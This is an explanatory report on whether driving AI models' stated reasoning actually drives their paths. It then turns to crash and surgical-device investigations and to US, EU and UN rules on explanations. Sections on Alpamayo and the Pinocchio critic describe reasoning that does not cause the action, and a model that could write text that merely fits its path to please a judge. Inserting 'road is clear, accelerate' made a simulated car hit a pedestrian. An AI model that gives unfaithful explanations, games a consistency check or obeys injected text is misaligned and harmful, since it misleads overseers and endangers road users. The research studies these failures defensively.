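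Manalu and colleagues describe the link between reasoning and driving as weak, even for Alpamayo 1.5, because changing the meaning of its reasoning moved its path only about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras. Nguyen and colleagues call the same model's reasoning strongly causal. The two sets of results are more compatible than these descriptions suggest. Losing every camera is an extreme event for a car, so one changed sentence shouldn't be expected to have a similar effect. The change of meaning moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by about 2.1 metres on average. That is plenty if the edit turned a small move to the right into one to the left, but far too little if it turned "stop" into "keep going". An average over both kinds of edit can't show how well the model followed either.

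### Removing the object

Manalu and colleagues also ran the other form of the pedestrian experiment. They used image-editing software to erase the object named as the reason in each model's text, such as a stopped truck, from every frame, along with its shadow and reflections. People checked the edited images and discarded any that still showed signs of the object. The models then generated new text and new paths.

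The new text never treated the missing object as still present. This is good evidence that the text depended on the images, and a more encouraging result than DriveBench's. But the path did not always change when the text did. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would move right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of the lane. Without the truck, it wrote that it would move left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the two paths were almost the same.

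In that scene, the truck was evidently not needed to produce the path, so the original explanation was misleading even though the truck was there. Manalu and colleagues give examples of such failures but do not report how common they are.

### Training for consistency

Developers can reward a model during training when its text and path agree. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that this kind of reinforcement learning improved consistency between reasoning and action by 37% and reasoning quality, as judged by another AI model, by 45%. The paper argues that reasons should directly shape the path, not merely accompany it.

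Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, accept that agreement is necessary but argue that it is not enough. For 200 samples, an annotator compared Alpamayo's outputs from before and after reinforcement learning. The paths often improved even when the text stayed the same or got worse, which suggests that the model could get better at driving without using better reasons.

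Their remedy is a critic called Pinocchio, a smaller model that looks for inconsistencies at each stage of the reasoning. It checks five links:

- between the images and the description of the scene
- between the description and the justification
- between the justification and the decision
- between the decision and the path
- between the justification and the path

Pinocchio needed many labelled examples for training. Four people judged 100 pieces of reasoning, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the majority on 87% to 95% of them, depending on the link. Gemini then labelled the full collection, and Pinocchio learned from those labels.

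The driving model's reward combined the accuracy of its path with Pinocchio's judgements:

reward = −(average path error) + Σ log c

where c is the probability that Pinocchio gives to a link being consistent. A link with c = 0.9 costs the model about 0.1, while one with c = 0.1 costs 2.3. A third part of the reward, weighted equally with these two but left out here, was for keeping to the required format.

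The researchers trained the model on American roads and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

| Training | Average path error | Outputs judged consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples only | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Then rewarded for accurate paths | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Then rewarded for reasons like an expert's | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Then rewarded by Pinocchio and for accurate paths | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

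Pinocchio made the reasoning more consistent but slightly reduced accuracy. Gemini both supplied the labels for training Pinocchio and judged the final results, so part of the gain in consistency may come from learning to write what Gemini accepts. New judgements by people would help settle this.

Foutter and colleagues also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes. The path responded appropriately in 31.8% of them and the text in 18.2%, but both responded and agreed in only about five scenes (7.6%), compared with about three for Alpamayo 1.5. The difference is too small to show that training for consistency helps in emergencies. When the path did respond to the hazard, the text usually did not properly explain why.

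Even perfect scores on all five links would not prove that the stated reasons determined the path. Foutter and colleagues show that if the path does come from the reasoning, an ideal judge will find every link consistent. But a model could also score perfectly by working out its path from the images alone and learning to write text that always fits it. The team's tests changed the scene but not the text, so they don't show whether Pinocchio strengthened the text's influence on the path.

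The best evidence that training can make a model's path depend more on its stated reason comes from comparing the two Alpamayo models. According to Manalu and colleagues, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to train Alpamayo 1.5 but not the released version of Alpamayo-R1. When they replaced the reason with one from another scene, the effect on the path was 0.07 metres for Alpamayo-R1 and 0.48 metres for Alpamayo 1.5. Nguyen and colleagues also found effects three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1. Both groups attribute the difference mainly to reinforcement learning, but the cause is uncertain because NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* states that the newer model is also built on a different vision-language model, and Nguyen and colleagues mention additional training data.

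A stronger link between text and driving also means that false text affects the car more. On one empty simulated road, Alpamayo 1.5 generated text about speed bumps and animals that weren't there, and the car got stuck in all four trials. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted an instruction to accelerate, it completed the route every time. They then inserted "road is clear, accelerate" when there was a pedestrian near the kerb. With the model's own text, the car had always stopped, but with the inserted text it hit the pedestrian in all four trials. When the pedestrian was in the middle of the road, it hit the pedestrian in three of four. The false text had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane.

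The simulator probably exaggerated the text's influence here too, but if any model's path follows its text, the text is a better explanation and its mistakes are more dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues suggest catching false statements before they affect the path, or limiting the text's influence on safety-critical decisions. The second option would make the text a less complete explanation of those decisions.

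## Investigations of crashes and surgical injuries

Engineers testing a driving model can erase a pedestrian or rewrite a sentence and run the model again. After someone has been hurt, an investigator can do this only if the recordings and software still exist and their owner hands them over. In two crashes involving automated cars, investigators had enough of both to explain what the cars did and didn't need a heat map. The public record isn't enough to establish whether AI played any part in a series of injuries during sinus surgery.

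### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 72 km/h, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over. The US National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, investigated. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists what the software computed in the last seconds before the impact.

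The car had eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Software combined their data to find objects and labelled each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its label. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along it. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it predicted that they would stay where they were.

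| Seconds before impact | Label for the woman | Earlier positions used? | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None yet | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | No | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | No | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Yes | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other (lidar) | Only while the label lasts | Switches between the two paths above |
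| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | No | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Yes | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other (lidar) | No | Stays still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | No | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Suppose a person is 7.0 metres to the left of the car's path and, a second later, 5.6 metres. The software can calculate that she is walking at 1.4 metres per second and will reach the path four seconds later. But if her label changes at that moment, the software has only her latest position, can't calculate a speed, and predicts that she will stay there.

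The software had other faults besides this rule. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the label had lasted long enough for the software to use earlier positions, but it still wrongly predicted travel along a lane, as is normal for vehicles and bicycles. The software never labelled the woman as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk, although it might have predicted a crossing from her movement if it had kept the label.

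The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it didn't brake hard. Uber had programmed a one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow down gently. A log can show that the car didn't brake hard, but investigators needed Uber's design information to learn that Uber had intended this.

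The effect of the delay can also be estimated roughly from these figures. The car had about 22 metres left 1.2 seconds before impact, and police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Because brakes take a moment to reach full force, the car would probably still have hit her, but at far less than the actual 63 km/h.

### Labels that people could read

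Uber gave the NTSB a playback of the sensor and vehicle data. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, published one frame of it, from about 1.3 seconds before impact, with bands marking the distance ahead, lines for the centres of the mapped lanes and shading for the car's path. Its article, based on the preliminary findings, correctly attributed the car's failure to slow to its built-in emergency braking being off. The final report traced the failure back several more seconds, to the labels and the predicted paths.

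The log was informative because its intermediate results had meanings that people understand, much like the tissue map in the retinal system. The log doesn't show why the software labelled a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. A faithful explanation of the labelling might have helped, but Uber could fix much of the system without one. The company changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and it removed the one-second delay.

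A model that computes a path directly from camera images may produce no such labels to log. Alpamayo's log could include its reasoning text, but an investigator would first have to establish whether that text had influenced the path.

The published timeline also contains little information about the car's image processing, because it attributes every label to radar or lidar. The forward camera's recording is poor evidence of what an attentive driver could have seen. The woman becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact, but a police officer who drove the same car at the crash site four nights later, in the same lighting, could see from 194 metres away a colleague who was standing in for her.

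Investigators checked the operator's explanation against records too. She told them she had been attending to the car's tablet, which operators used to report problems. The tablet's log showed no interaction then, and records from a streaming service showed that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip. A camera inside the car had filmed her looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as contributing factors, so the software's errors explain only part of the crash.

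### Why a Cruise car moved again

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at about 30 km/h, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then drove about 6 metres further with her underneath. Cruise (2024) published a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired, that explains why the car moved again.

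1. Just before the impact, the woman lay on the road, where the lidars that supplied the collision software could see only her raised leg.
2. The software that detects collisions looked up her last tracked position, which was wrong, and concluded that the impact was on the car's side.
3. For a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop. For a side impact, its instructions were to pull over in the outermost lane.
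4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map marked the edge of the lane wrongly, so it drove on.
5. The left rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others. The software treated this as a malfunction and stopped the car.

Exponent ruled out misclassification as a cause of the dragging, although Cruise's software had repeatedly lost the label "pedestrian" in the last second. After a collision, the software treats every object that isn't a vehicle like a pedestrian, so the correct label would have led to the same response. Without the design documents, an investigator could easily have blamed the lost label, especially one who knew about Tempe.

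The wide-angle camera on the car's left side had the woman's feet and lower legs in view from the collision until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but neither labelled nor tracked them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

Exponent was more lenient about the collision itself. To avoid it, the car would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, when the woman had just landed in its lane, 6.55 metres ahead. It sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before impact. People typically need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect, so a human driver would probably have hit her too. But the car had predicted paths for the woman and the other car that were consistent with a collision between them, and it did not account for where that collision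 might throw her.

### Who controlled the evidence

Exponent reviewed the recorded data frame by frame with Cruise's viewing software and interviewed Cruise's engineers. It states that it relied on information from Cruise and can't guarantee that the information was accurate or complete. It also lacked time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. In the published version, redactions cover whole pages of the analysis around the impact, so outsiders can follow the argument but can't check all of the evidence.

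Cruise's control over the records mattered from the first day. By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. In meetings with officials that day, Cruise played or tried to play the full video, but in most of them it didn't mention the dragging, and poor internet connections may have prevented officials from seeing it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned about the dragging from another agency. The car's log dated events to hundredths of a second, but the law firm that investigated for Cruise could not determine conclusively which video the company had shown the department.

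Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the law firm's report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves out GM's, even though GM was also a client of the firm.

### Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes

On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 in California, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Six days later, the state restricted Waymo's freeway driving as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* also describes a widely shared video of a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back traffic. Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway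 rides nationwide. The company says no collisions or injuries resulted.

At least three failures could put a car in a closed lane. The cameras and other sensors may have missed the cones. The software may have detected the cones but relied on a map that marked the lane as open. Or it may have correctly classified the lane as closed and still planned a path through a gap. A bystander could not tell these failures apart, but each needs a different repair. A table like the one from Tempe, listing the objects the car had detected and the lanes it had classified as open, would show which failure occurred.

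Claims Journal (2026) quotes criticism that driverless vehicles "failed to recognize and respond to" flares, traffic cones and similar signs of danger. The phrase covers two different faults, because image-processing software recognises a cone and planning software responds to it.

The publication also reports that Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because a software problem could make them enter closed freeway construction zones and continue driving. Similar events occurred five months later. They may have had a different cause, or the repair may have covered only some closures. A developer can replay the June events to show that new software handles them, but must also test closures with other layouts.

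### Reports about a sinus navigation system

Sinus surgeons work close to the brain and the carotid arteries. The TruDi navigation system shows them where their instruments are inside the patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the system would use machine learning. The February 2026 Reuters article *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* compares the reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received before and after this change.

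In the about three years that TruDi was on sale before the change, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since the change, it has received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly after the system allegedly gave surgeons wrong information about the position of their instruments.

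Two patients who had strokes after damage to a carotid artery sued, alleging that the AI in the TruDi system had contributed to their injuries. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" that the system or its AI caused any injury.

Reports rose from about 2.7 a year (eight in three years) to 25 a year (100 in four years), roughly a ninefold increase, but the number of operations may also have grown. If surgeons had used TruDi in 4,000 operations before the change and 50,000 after it, both periods would have had one report for every 500 operations. The FDA also warns that reports can be incomplete, that it sometimes receives several about one incident, and that reports alone can't be used to establish blame.

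It isn't obvious how the AI would have caused the reported errors. According to Acclarent, it identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the doctor chooses. Most of the alleged errors concerned the position of instruments, which a navigation system tracks with or without AI. The new software might have affected this tracking too, or the errors might be unrelated to it.

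### What would have settled the TruDi cases

To find the cause of one injury, an investigator would need the patient's scan, the exact software version, a log of the instrument's position, a recording of what the screen showed, and the video from the endoscope. A scan taken after the injury could show where the artery was damaged. The following tests could then distinguish between the most likely causes.

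| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| The AI identified the anatomy wrongly | Run the scan through the same software version and have a radiologist check the result |
| The system aligned the scan wrongly with the patient's head | Find a moment when the instrument touched a recognisable landmark, and compare its position on the screen with the video |
| The position was right at first but drifted later | Repeat that comparison at several points in the operation |
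| The screen was right, but the surgeon didn't use it | Compare the screen recording with the surgeon's movements |

Investigators could also run the saved data through the last version without AI. If that version misplaces the instrument in the same way, the update didn't cause the error. If it places the instrument correctly, something in the update caused the error, though not necessarily the machine learning, since updates often change several things at once. The recordings kept from the work on pituitary outlines would make many such checks possible.

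Some of this evidence may exist for the two strokes, but a court order keeps material from both lawsuits confidential. One patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". That could have happened because the screen was misleading or because the surgeon wasn't watching it. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations, so the device isn't the only factor the two cases have in common.

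One lawsuit also alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Nobody can judge that figure without knowing what the company measured. An average Dice score of 80% might be good for anatomical outlines, but a system that showed an instrument in the right place only 80% of the time would be unusable.

Reuters describes another device whose reported errors are easier to check. A 2025 report alleged that Sonio Detect, which analyses prenatal ultrasound images, attached the wrong labels to parts of the fetus. If the clinic saved the labelled image, a specialist could confirm or reject this without knowing how the software works. The manufacturer says the report doesn't indicate a safety problem.

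The other case concerns at least 16 reports that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 episodes and concluded that its device had missed only one, but it declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each. The company evidently had enough data to reach a conclusion, but outsiders have to rely on its account.

### Replay as a test

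Replay can mean playing back a log, running software again on recorded data, or simulating the event. Playing back a log shows what the software computed at the time. Most of the explanations of the Tempe and San Francisco crashes came from played-back logs and design information. To test a suspected cause, an engineer has to change one thing, such as the rule about discarding positions, and run the software again on the recorded data.

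Such a rerun is exact only until the changed software acts differently from the original. If the Uber car had braked four seconds before impact, it would have been further back in every later frame, and the recordings would no longer have matched its position. From then on, the engineer needs a simulator to supply what the sensors would have detected.

Uber simulated the Tempe crash with its software from September 2018. The new version recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and braked in time to avoid her. This is good evidence that the new version could handle this crash. It doesn't show how much the tracking rule had mattered, because Uber had also changed several other things. Uber's engineers also knew which case the new software had to pass.

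Volvo simulated the crash with the car's standard emergency braking, which Uber's system had switched off. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her walking speed and direction, and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. But the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the central failure in Uber's system was that it didn't recognise her. The result supports leaving the standard braking on, but it may overstate how well the braking would have worked that night.

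The Volvo's own control modules had stored data from just before and after the impact, and the NTSB verified that their figures for the car's movement agreed with Uber's log. These data could not confirm Uber's object labels, because the Volvo's driver assistance was off and had recorded nothing about what it would have detected. A second recorder in a car would be most useful to investigators if it also stored intermediate results such as labels, so that they didn't have to rely on the developer's log alone.

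### From single cases to rates

Even a complete explanation of one crash can't show how often the same fault occurs, because investigators study the fault only after it has caused harm. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. If the software had repeatedly switched an object's label on 500 of those trips, one crash would mean a crash risk of 0.2% per affected trip. If it had done so on 25,000 trips, the risk would be 0.004%. Uber could have searched its logs for the actual number, but investigators can't determine it from the crash alone.

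Crash counts also can't be converted to a rate without the distance driven. For example, before the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its cars in automated mode over about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from a US research institute funded by insurers, explains that companies have to report crashes but not mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other companies don't.

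With that information, the institute could compare Waymo with human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, enough to study rarer kinds of crash.

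A low crash rate is consistent with California's freeway restrictions. A car that enters a closed construction zone without hitting anything adds miles but no crash, which slightly lowers the company's crash rate. To estimate this danger, regulators would need to know how many closures the cars encountered and how many they entered.

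## What regulators require

US law has a rule that turns on whether a professional can check the basis of a program's recommendation, but the rule excludes software that analyses medical images. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, a developer must intend the software to meet all four of these criteria:

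1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

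FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The FDA lists the current version, dated 29 January 2026, as final guidance. The criteria are law, but the agency's interpretation is not binding.

### Why a good explanation cannot exempt image software

Under the first criterion, software that outlines structures, measures them or highlights abnormalities in an image remains a device, however well it explains its results. The FDA's definition of a medical image covers any image acquired for a medical purpose, so it seems to include the endoscope video behind the pituitary outline. It also covers ordinary photographs if software analyses them for a medical purpose. In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Carey quotes the radiology AI researcher Bill Lotter, who expects the new guidance to have little effect on traditional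 radiology AI because of this criterion.

The FDA treats software that analyses medical images differently from software that only processes text about them. A program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a suggested diagnosis can avoid FDA enforcement. If the program also analyses the scan to produce those findings, the FDA regulates it as a device, and the developer may need clearance or approval before selling it. In 2025, four FDA researchers published a framework for assessing explanations, but it is a proposal and adds no legal requirement.

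### What independent review takes

For software that works from records and reports, the FDA recommends that developers tell the professional:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- which inputs it needs, and of what quality
- how the developer built and validated the algorithm, on what data and with what results
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data

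One of the FDA's examples fails this criterion. The software reads a patient's records, including the latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. But the doctor can't tell which information it takes from the records, whether the developer tested it on separate data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

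Most of this information helps a doctor judge whether the software suits the patient. Only the influential variables explain a particular output, and the FDA's recommendations don't include a test of whether the variables shown are the ones that influenced it. That is a small problem for software that matches a patient to a published guideline, because the doctor can look up the guideline, but it would be a much larger problem for a deep network.

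The FDA also does not accept that a professional can independently review software used for urgent decisions, because they are unlikely to have enough time. It adds that urgency increases automation bias, its term for over-reliance on software. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 guidance moved most of this reasoning from the third criterion to the fourth. A live outline in an operating theatre would therefore probably fail the fourth criterion as well as the first.

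### Transparency and oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems. For regulated products such as medical devices, a system is high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and if the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body.

A safety component is either meant to reduce risks or would endanger people or property if it failed. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of AI that makes a gas boiler more efficient. The AI is a safety component if its failure could cause carbon monoxide to form, even though saving gas is not a safety function. By the same reasoning, if a wrong surgical outline could injure a patient, a manufacturer could not avoid the duties just by calling the outline an aid.

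The European Commission's current text of *Article 13* requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, how the provider measured it, and the circumstances that could reduce it. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider could reasonably conclude that it must describe any explanation feature the system has but does not have to build one.

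*Article 14*, in the Commission's text, covers human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to:

- understand its capabilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly, with the help of any available interpretation tools
- disregard or override the output
- stop the system safely

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that this oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data. The errors that remain are often the hardest to notice.

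Making users aware of over-reliance is a weak safeguard if it means only a warning in a manual. In the experiments with doctors, participants accepted many wrong answers even when they had an explanation. Article 14 sets no limit on how many wrong outputs users may accept, but it requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a regulator could use that word to demand a trial with users. European standards could specify what providers must show, but they are late, which is one reason legislators postponed these duties.

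### When the duties apply

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the AI Act's timetable in July 2026. According to the European Commission (2026), most of the Act's rules started to apply on 2 August 2026, but Articles 13 and 14 did not.

| System | Do Articles 13 and 14 apply directly? | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in medical devices | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency patient triage | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
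| AI safety components in cars and aircraft | No | Depends on separate vehicle and aviation rules |

Many medical systems could avoid the duties for years after 2028. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the start date, it can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Disputes seem likely over whether retraining a network is a significant change, since developers retrain often. The pituitary team, for example, retrained its network between operating sessions.

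The duties themselves may also shrink. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people as well as the AI Act does, and can limit the Act's requirements there. MedTech Europe, which represents medical device makers, reports that the European Parliament wanted to move all AI requirements for devices into device law, but the Council, which represents national governments, opposed this and prevailed. Team-NB, an association of bodies that certify medical devices, confirms that the Act's requirements therefore still apply directly.

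In December 2025, the European Commission (2025) proposed revising device law and changing the AI Act's list of product laws. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), the proposal would make the device rules the primary framework.

Cars and aircraft are in Section B of the Act's list. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to them directly, and these include neither the transparency nor the oversight duty. The European Union expects sector laws to adopt corresponding requirements "in due course". A carmaker in December 2026 therefore has no duty under Article 13 to explain what its image-processing component does.

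### Who can demand an explanation

*Article 86* in the Commission's text gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly harms them. The deployer must explain the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, but does not have to explain what the network computed.

The right covers only the uses listed in Annex III, except those under critical infrastructure. The list on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes emergency patient triage, credit scoring and ambulance dispatch. A patient ranked as less urgent by a triage system might therefore have a right to an explanation. The right generally would not extend to a patient injured because an outline covered an artery, or to a pedestrian hit by an automated car. According to AlgoSoc, the right applies only where EU data protection law does not already provide one.

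Even for triage, the starting date is unclear. Legislators did not postpone Article 86, but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so the right seems unenforceable before then.

### Explanations for engineers and for flight crews

Aviation guidance separates the audiences for an explanation more clearly. The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning, which is guidance and not law, covers systems that enhance what people can do and systems that work with them as a team. Its contents list places "development & post-ops" explainability under AI assurance and operational explainability under human factors.

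The first kind of explanation is for people who build, approve or investigate a system. They need to know how the model produces its outputs, and EASA also wants developers to record the data needed to explain after a flight how the model behaved. The second kind is for the crew, and must be clear, relevant to the task, suitably detailed and delivered when they can use it.

With the taxiing aircraft, for example, no single display could serve a pilot, an engineer and an investigator. The pilot may need only a prompt warning that the estimated position is unreliable, so that they can look outside and steer. The engineer might want a solver's proof, even if it takes a long time to produce, and the investigator would want the recordings and the exact software version.

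These ideas may become legally binding through the AI Act. The July 2026 regulation requires the Commission to take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems when it writes new aviation rules on AI safety components.

### A safety case for automated cars

In June 2026, a UN vehicle forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) said they would enter into force in late July. Countries can use one of them, a technical regulation, as a framework for their own rules.

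Its central requirement is a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must also run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor and report on its safety after release. These main duties do not include explaining individual driving decisions to passengers or anyone else.

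A session report on GlobalAutoRegs records that the drafts relied more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict tests with a pass mark. To see what that means, suppose a manufacturer claims that its cars almost never enter closed lanes. As evidence, it reports that they stayed out of all 3,000 closures in a test. If p is the chance of entering a closure, the chance of no entries in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence, of

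p ≈ 3/n

or about 0.1% here. That limit holds only if the test closures resemble those on real roads and the software has not changed. A regulator therefore has to examine how the manufacturer chose the closures, and reports from cars in use have to reveal the layouts it missed.

The drafts also contained specifications for recorded data, which negotiators were amending, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Whether those specifications included object labels and predicted paths would matter greatly after a crash like the one in Tempe. Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs covers how the system and its users interact and which kinds of event manufacturers must report, but it adds no new duties.

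A manufacturer could still use explanations in its safety case. But if it relied on a driving model's reasoning text, it would first need to show that the text influenced the path.

### What counts as proof

The regimes accept different kinds of evidence, and none of the duties described here sets a minimum standard for an explanation's fidelity.

| | US exemption (not open to image software) | EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | UN automated-driving rules |
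|---|---|---|---|
| Information supplied | Inputs, methods, validation results and patient-specific facts | Instructions covering accuracy, limits and oversight | Safety case |
| User testing | Sometimes needed | No specific test | Guidance on interactions with users |
| Performance testing | Developer describes its validation studies | Provider states tested accuracy | Simulation, track and road tests |
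| Logs | Not among the criteria | Instructions for collecting and interpreting logs, where relevant | Data recording and reports from cars in use |

Supplying information is the easiest of these to prove, because an official can read the instructions and check that each item is there. It also tells officials the least about what users do. Doctors could have an accurate manual that clearly describes the heat maps and still accept most of the system's wrong answers. User testing would reveal this, but the FDA says only that developers "may need" it in some cases.

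### The dispute over what to require

*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer federation BEUC, argues that explanations should be compulsory because without them people can't challenge unfair or wrong decisions, and companies escape scrutiny. BEUC campaigned for Article 86 and wants explanations that let people recognise when someone has violated their rights.

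That argument is strongest when the person affected knows the relevant facts. Someone refused a loan because of an income figure can tell if the figure is wrong, but a patient can't tell whether a heat map of their scan is faithful. The patient would still benefit from learning that software had ranked the scan and that no radiologist had looked at it. Rudin's call for readable models goes further than a right to an explanation.

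Afroogh and colleagues disagree and would instead rely on expert testing and certification. The UN rules tend towards the same approach, and the representative of the international carmakers' organisation welcomed the drafts as a basis for certification. Performance tests can measure how often a system fails even if nobody understands the network, and a plausible but false explanation can't improve the test result. But the tests cover only the conditions someone thought to include, and the manufacturer usually runs the tests.

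Regulators could also require manufacturers to test the explanations themselves. A manufacturer that presents a heat map or certainty score as a safeguard would have to show, in a trial with errors deliberately inserted into the outputs, that users accept fewer wrong outputs with it than without it. Such a trial would cost more than writing instructions, but the trials with surgeons and doctors show that it is feasible.
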